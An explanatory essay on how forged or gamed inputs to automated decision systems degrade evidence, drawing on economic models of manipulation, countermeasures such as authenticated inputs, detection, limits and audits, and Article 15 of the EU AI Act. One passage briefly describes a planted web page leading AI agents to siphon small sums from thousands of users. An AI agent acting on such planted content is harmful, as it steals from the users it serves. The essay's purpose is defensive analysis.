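The stricter standard burdens some qualified applicants. Those who are good enough but fall short of the raised bar have to falsify too, much like an employee who recreates a lost receipt for a real lunch. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification because it gets the right people approved, and they prove that the best test depends on it. In one of their illustrations, the examiner makes no mistakes, but applicants can lose more than half of what they would gain under full information. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) notes that designs that give nobody a reason to falsify have the advantage of putting no such burden on applicants.

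When faking is cheap, the examiner may have to turn away qualified people as well. Suppose there are only two kinds of applicant, qualified and unqualified, and approving everyone would do more harm than good. If faking costs $10, approving everyone who meets the standard requires also approving 90% of the unqualified, so that they have no reason to fake. The examiner does better by approving only 10% of those who meet the standard and nobody else. If faking costs $1, the share approved falls to 1%, and if faking is free, the test is useless.

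### Why higher stakes make evidence worse

Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that applicants of equal quality can fake equally easily. Frankel and Kartik (2019) drop that assumption in *Muddled Information*. Each person in their model has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can improve on it. A lender who sees a good credit score can't tell whether the borrower is prudent or just knows which accounts to open and close. As the reward for a good score rises, the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

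They also find that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. For instance, if landlords started to choose tenants by credit score, banks might learn less from the scores.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out what a decision-maker should do about this. The data that person x supplies are

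x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m is how easy the data are to manipulate, and β is how strongly the decision depends on them. The decision-maker wants the outcome to match η as closely as possible. If m is 1, and η and γ are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the loss from giving real differences too little weight, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming. The table applies this formula to four rules, assuming both traits average zero.

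| Rule | β | Variation in the data that is genuine | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Best rule, fixed in advance | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Rule refitted until it stops changing | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Rule fitted before anyone had a reason to game it | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

Because people react to the last rule, it performs no better than ignoring the data, though it would be perfect if they didn't. Refitting the rule to the manipulated data helps a great deal, and setting β slightly below the value where refitting settles does better still. At that value the rule is already the best response to the data, so lowering β slightly barely worsens the fit, while the resulting drop in gaming is an immediate gain.

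Sticking to the lower weight is harder, because at 0.59 people game less, the data improve, and a fresh analysis would recommend raising the weight to 0.74. Following that recommendation brings the gaming back. The shop manager who stopped counting crates after a year without a discrepancy may have made this mistake, since the delivery notes could have been accurate partly because someone was counting.

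*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who tests a worker on probation, where a bad worker can manipulate the evidence. An employer who can commit to a testing plan in advance keeps the test the same throughout, even when nearly certain whether the worker is good or bad.

Competition makes commitment harder. As Frankel and Kartik point out, a bank that deliberately underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to its rivals, so banks end up using the refitted rule. An insurer that inspects cars in person could lose customers to one that pays within minutes based on a photograph. Better decisions might require regulation or an agreement among the firms.

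### Where the models fit AI systems badly

When forging is free, both models lead to the same bleak advice. The examiner learns nothing from Perez-Richet and Skreta's test, and Frankel and Kartik's best β falls towards zero as manipulation gets easier. But forgery can be costly even when the fake image is free to make, because Perez-Richet and Skreta count expected fines and damage to reputation as part of the cost. An employee who submits a fake receipt risks losing their job, while someone who anonymously posts a false web page risks very little.

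A more awkward problem is that a stricter standard works only if evidence that meets it costs more to fake. In the model, bigger lies cost more, but an image generator produces a receipt for $12,900 as easily as one for $32. Asking for a sharper picture or a more detailed invoice adds almost nothing to the forger's costs, so the examiner has to demand a different kind of evidence, such as a matching card payment.

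These systems also mostly can't reward honesty by approving some applicants who are honest but unqualified. An employee who didn't have lunch doesn't file a claim saying so, so the company has no such claims to approve 60% of the time. A border gate could in principle admit 60% of the people who openly present someone else's passport, but no government would agree to that. Designers of these systems can still borrow the idea of making forgery expensive.

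A different weakness of Frankel and Kartik's model is that gaming makes evidence worse only if people differ in how much they do it. If everyone inflated their data equally, the decision-maker could subtract the same amount from each. Image generators have removed much of the difference in skill but not the difference in scruples, which the model also counts as gaming ability, so gaming still makes the evidence worse.

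None of the three papers varies how accurately a system reads its input, so they can't show directly that better perception invites more forgery. They do show that what an organisation does with the reading affects how much forgery it gets.

### Requiring authenticated inputs

An organisation that installs a more accurate reader could require proof of where each input came from, such as a signed photograph or a scan sent directly by the clinic. This is the closest practical equivalent to raising the cost of faking from $40 to $80, because a convincing picture is no longer enough. The forger has to compromise or fool a device, or corrupt someone inside the process.

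The main objection is that many honest people can't comply. Some have old phones, some have X-rays on film from a hospital that has since closed, and some lost their papers in a fire or while fleeing a war. Old records are especially difficult because nobody can go back to when they were created and sign them. A strict rule would treat all these people as forgers, including some of those with the most at stake.

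Proof of origin can also expose people. A record of when, where and on what device someone took a photograph may be harmless in an insurance claim but dangerous for a worker documenting an employer's abuses. Whoever keeps the list of approved devices also influences whose evidence is accepted.

Most organisations would therefore need a second route, which costs money. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims averaging $2,400, of which 100 are fake, and 40% of honest claimants can't supply a signed photograph. It would have to inspect 3,960 honest claims along with the 100 fakes. At $50 each, the inspections would cost $203,000 and save at most $240,000. If claims averaged $500, the inspections would save at most $50,000. The numbers are invented, but it seems better to keep the requirement for decisions where a forgery would do a lot of damage. The second route also has to be hard to fake,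 because forgers will use whichever is easier.

### Adding forgery detection

Detection works on whatever people submit, so it requires nothing extra from those with old phones or old papers. Perez-Richet and Skreta also make a strong theoretical case for detection, arguing that when faking is free, no test gives the examiner useful information without it.

In the second model, the examiner learns how much faking occurs but not which cases are fake. Suppose a recruitment agency sends a company certificates for 100 candidates, 30 of whom are qualified. The company gains $1,000 from each qualified hire and loses $1,000 on each unqualified one. The agency wants as many hires as possible, and faking a certificate costs nothing.

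If the company's software reads every certificate perfectly, the agency will fake exactly 30. The company then sees 60 good certificates, half of them fake, and breaks even by hiring all 60, which the model assumes it does. With any more fakes, it would hire nobody. Because the company only breaks even, the software is worth no more to it than having no software.

A less exact test does better. It has three results, and the company deliberately lets some candidates of both kinds come out as inconclusive.

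| | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail | Hires | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faking: qualified | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | $30,000 |
| No faking: unqualified | 0 | 10 | 60 | 10 | −$10,000 |
| 30 faked: qualified | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 | $20,000 |
| 30 faked: unqualified | 20 | about 16 | about 34 | 20 | −$20,000 |

Without faking, the inconclusive group breaks even, so the company hires all 20. Once the agency fakes anything, unqualified candidates outnumber qualified ones in that group and the company stops hiring from it. The agency gets 40 hires either way, so it has no reason to cheat, and the company ends up $20,000 better off. For two kinds of applicant, Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best test of this sort preserves at least half the value of full information, even when faking is free.

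That result depends on knowing exactly how much faking there is, and no detector for receipts or X-rays is nearly that accurate. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect imperfect detection to help too, but they didn't model it. Detection would work better against an agency or a supplier that submits many documents than against a stranger who submits one.

False alarms are the main social harm. They are likely to affect people with unusual-looking documents, such as a foreign payslip or a faded certificate, who may find it hard to prove that the documents are real. Comparing each claim with everyone else's can catch more forgeries, but it requires the organisation to store and search a lot of personal data.

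A better detector could increase forgery. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) studies what happens when a measure becomes harder, but not impossible, to game. If the measure sets a price, such as a wage or an interest rate, and initially reflects mostly gaming, the improvement increases gaming, because the market's trust in the measure rises faster than the measure's exposure to gaming falls. This doesn't happen when people compete by rank for a fixed number of places. A lender that replaces a poor detector with a mediocre one should therefore be slow to base its interest rates on uploaded payslips.

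### Limiting what one input can trigger

A company can limit payments backed only by a receipt to $100, and a bank can hold an agent's first payment to a new recipient until the customer confirms it. Neither rule requires anyone to work out whether the input is genuine, and people without approved devices can still get small things done. Frankel and Kartik's work on stakes suggests that people also have less reason to manipulate evidence when they can gain little from it.

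How well a limit deters forgery depends on what the forger stands to lose. If someone spends $1 on a fake, faces a 10% chance of detection and would lose a $50 deposit, the payoff formula shows that forging is profitable at any limit above about $7. A $100 limit therefore caps the loss but doesn't deter the attempt. For an employee with the same cost and chance of detection who would lose a job worth $50,000, forging is profitable only above about $5,600. Employees who forge $32 receipts presumably either put their chance of detection below about one in 1,600 or haven't calculated whether the risk is worthwhile.

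Forgers can also split a large claim into small ones, as the telecom worker with 11 receipts may have done. To stop this, the company has to limit each person's total as well, which means tracking everyone's claims. Attacks on AI agents split the theft automatically, because one planted page can take a small amount from each of thousands of users, none of whom loses enough to complain.

Limits hurt honest people when they need something large or urgent. A family whose house has flooded may need a hotel that night, and waiting a week for a second document would seriously harm them. Limits work well for payments that can wait and for irreversible actions, but poorly for emergencies.

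### Relying on the input less

An organisation can give the input less weight, whatever the size of the decision, by combining it with other evidence and continuing to audit a random sample. Frankel and Kartik recommend this, and they would reduce the weight most for the data that are easiest to manipulate. In their example, a credit score relies more on the length of someone's credit history and less on how much of their available credit they use, if the history is harder to change.

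An audit rate that the company fixes in advance, and keeps even when a year of audits finds nothing, is cheap to introduce and needs no special equipment. It also protects against a way AI systems fail, where people are tempted to drop the other checks because the reader has become more accurate.

But evidence that is hard to manipulate is often unavailable to some people. A young person or a recent immigrant has a short credit history however careful they are with money. Someone whose only evidence is one good document loses the most when that document counts for less. In Frankel and Kartik's model, accuracy improves on average, but decisions could still get worse for particular groups.

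The policy is also hard to defend in individual cases, because a claims handler has to tell a customer that the photograph looks fine but the insurer wants to inspect the car anyway. Managers will face pressure to make exceptions, and each one weakens the commitment that made the evidence reliable.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. Its fifth paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

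It isn't clear that this covers a forged payslip. The article describes such inputs as adversarial examples or model evasion, and in the usual adversarial example the model misreads its input. A system that reads a forged salary correctly hasn't made that kind of mistake, though a lender could say that approving the loan was a mistake. The applicant may also be an authorised user who submitted the file in the normal way, and it is debatable whether a missing authenticity check is a vulnerability in the system. However, the article's list of attacks isn't exhaustive, and it requires safeguards to suit the circumstances and the risks. A regulator could argue that a system deciding on uploaded documents needs some protection against false ones.

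Technical standards may settle the question. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a provider who follows the harmonised standards counts as complying with the Act, and that the Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 15. Neither the standards nor the guidelines were ready when the paper appeared in February 2025.

The obligations don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices, the obligations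 start on 2 August 2028.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that Annex III covers specified uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The annex does not cover every system in those areas, and software that approves lunch receipts may well fall outside it.

The fifth paragraph does not make deployment conditional on authenticated inputs or require stronger input checks as a system becomes more accurate. NIST's identity guidelines in the United States come closer, because they require remote face checks to meet a limit on recognition errors and to include controls on the source of the video.
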